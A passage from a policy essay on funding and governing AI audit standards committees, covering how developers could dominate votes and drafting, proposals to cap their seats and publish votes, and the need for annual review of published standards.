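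Developers can also steer a standard without controlling the fund's money, by having their staff sit on the committee. If a committee has 21 members and needs a two-thirds majority, or 14 votes, to approve a draft, eight members can block it. Five developers with one seat each would need only three allies, who might come from consulting firms that work for them.

Besides voting, committee members can have a large influence by writing the drafts. A member who gives one day a week for three years contributes about 0.6 of a person-year, which would cost around $276,000 at AVERI's rate. A frontier developer could easily afford that, but a university department or a consumer group might not. Developers' engineers could therefore do most of the drafting even if the committee's membership were balanced.

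Excluding the engineers would be a mistake, because they know which tests are practical and which would take six months to run. A better rule would limit developers and firms that depend on them to seven of the 21 seats, one too few for a veto, and require every vote to be published. The fund could also pay members who don't work in the industry for their time.

Writing the standards needs separate funding. In the United States, the accounting support fee pays for both the private board that writes accounting standards and the overseer of auditors. Before 2002 the board relied partly on voluntary contributions from companies and accounting firms, which could have stopped giving if they disliked a rule. A compulsory fee removes that threat, but the money would still come from industry, which the Council on Foreign Relations objects to. Taxpayers could probably afford to pay instead, since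 writing standards costs far less than auditing every developer.

Finally, a standard still needs money after it is published. Kalkar and colleagues point out that an audit method can stop being valid even if the system it tests has not changed, because new evidence may reveal behaviour that the method misses. A committee that disbands once its standard is published would leave auditors using an outdated test for years. The fund should set aside enough to review the standard at least once a year, and let it lapse if nobody carries out the review.
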